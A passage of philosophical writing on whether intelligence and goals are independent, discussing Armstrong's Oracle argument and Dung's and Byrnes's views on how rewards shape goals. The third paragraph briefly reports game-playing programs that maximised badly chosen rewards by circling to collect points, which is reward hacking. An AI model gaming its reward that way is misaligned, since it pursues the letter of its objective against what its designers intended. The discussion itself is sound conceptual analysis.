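Armstrong has a general argument that some other design will usually exist. Suppose someone could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a system with ordinary human intelligence and any goal they liked. That system would ask the Oracle about its options and choose whichever best served its goal. Together, the two systems would pursue the goal with superhuman skill. So someone who thinks a superintelligence can't have a certain goal must explain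 why nobody could build the Oracle, or why its predictions would become useless to anyone with that goal.

A critic could insist that a goal must be integrated with the most intelligent part of a system, but here it is in the other part. The pair still meets the condition in the same way the warehouse robot did, because whenever the pair makes a decision, it combines a ranking of outcomes with information about what leads to them. If the critic still denies that the pair *has* the goal, the restriction only affects how we describe the pair, which will bring about the result anyway.

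The argument works only if people could build an Oracle without giving it goals that interfered with its answers. A system may be able to learn to predict the whole world well only if it already cares about certain things. Dung considers a related question about training, where programs have become excellent at maximising all sorts of rewards in video games, including badly chosen ones that led them to go round in circles collecting points. If the reward determines the goal, this suggests that skill and goals are independent. But on Byrnes's account of learning, the reward may not determine the goal, because an agent can end up wanting things other than its reward. Dung uses "goal" more loosely, to mean a pattern in behaviour, and he leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also train a system to handle many complex tasks in the real world. If only a few kinds of reward could do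 that, highly intelligent systems trained this way would have a narrower range of goals.
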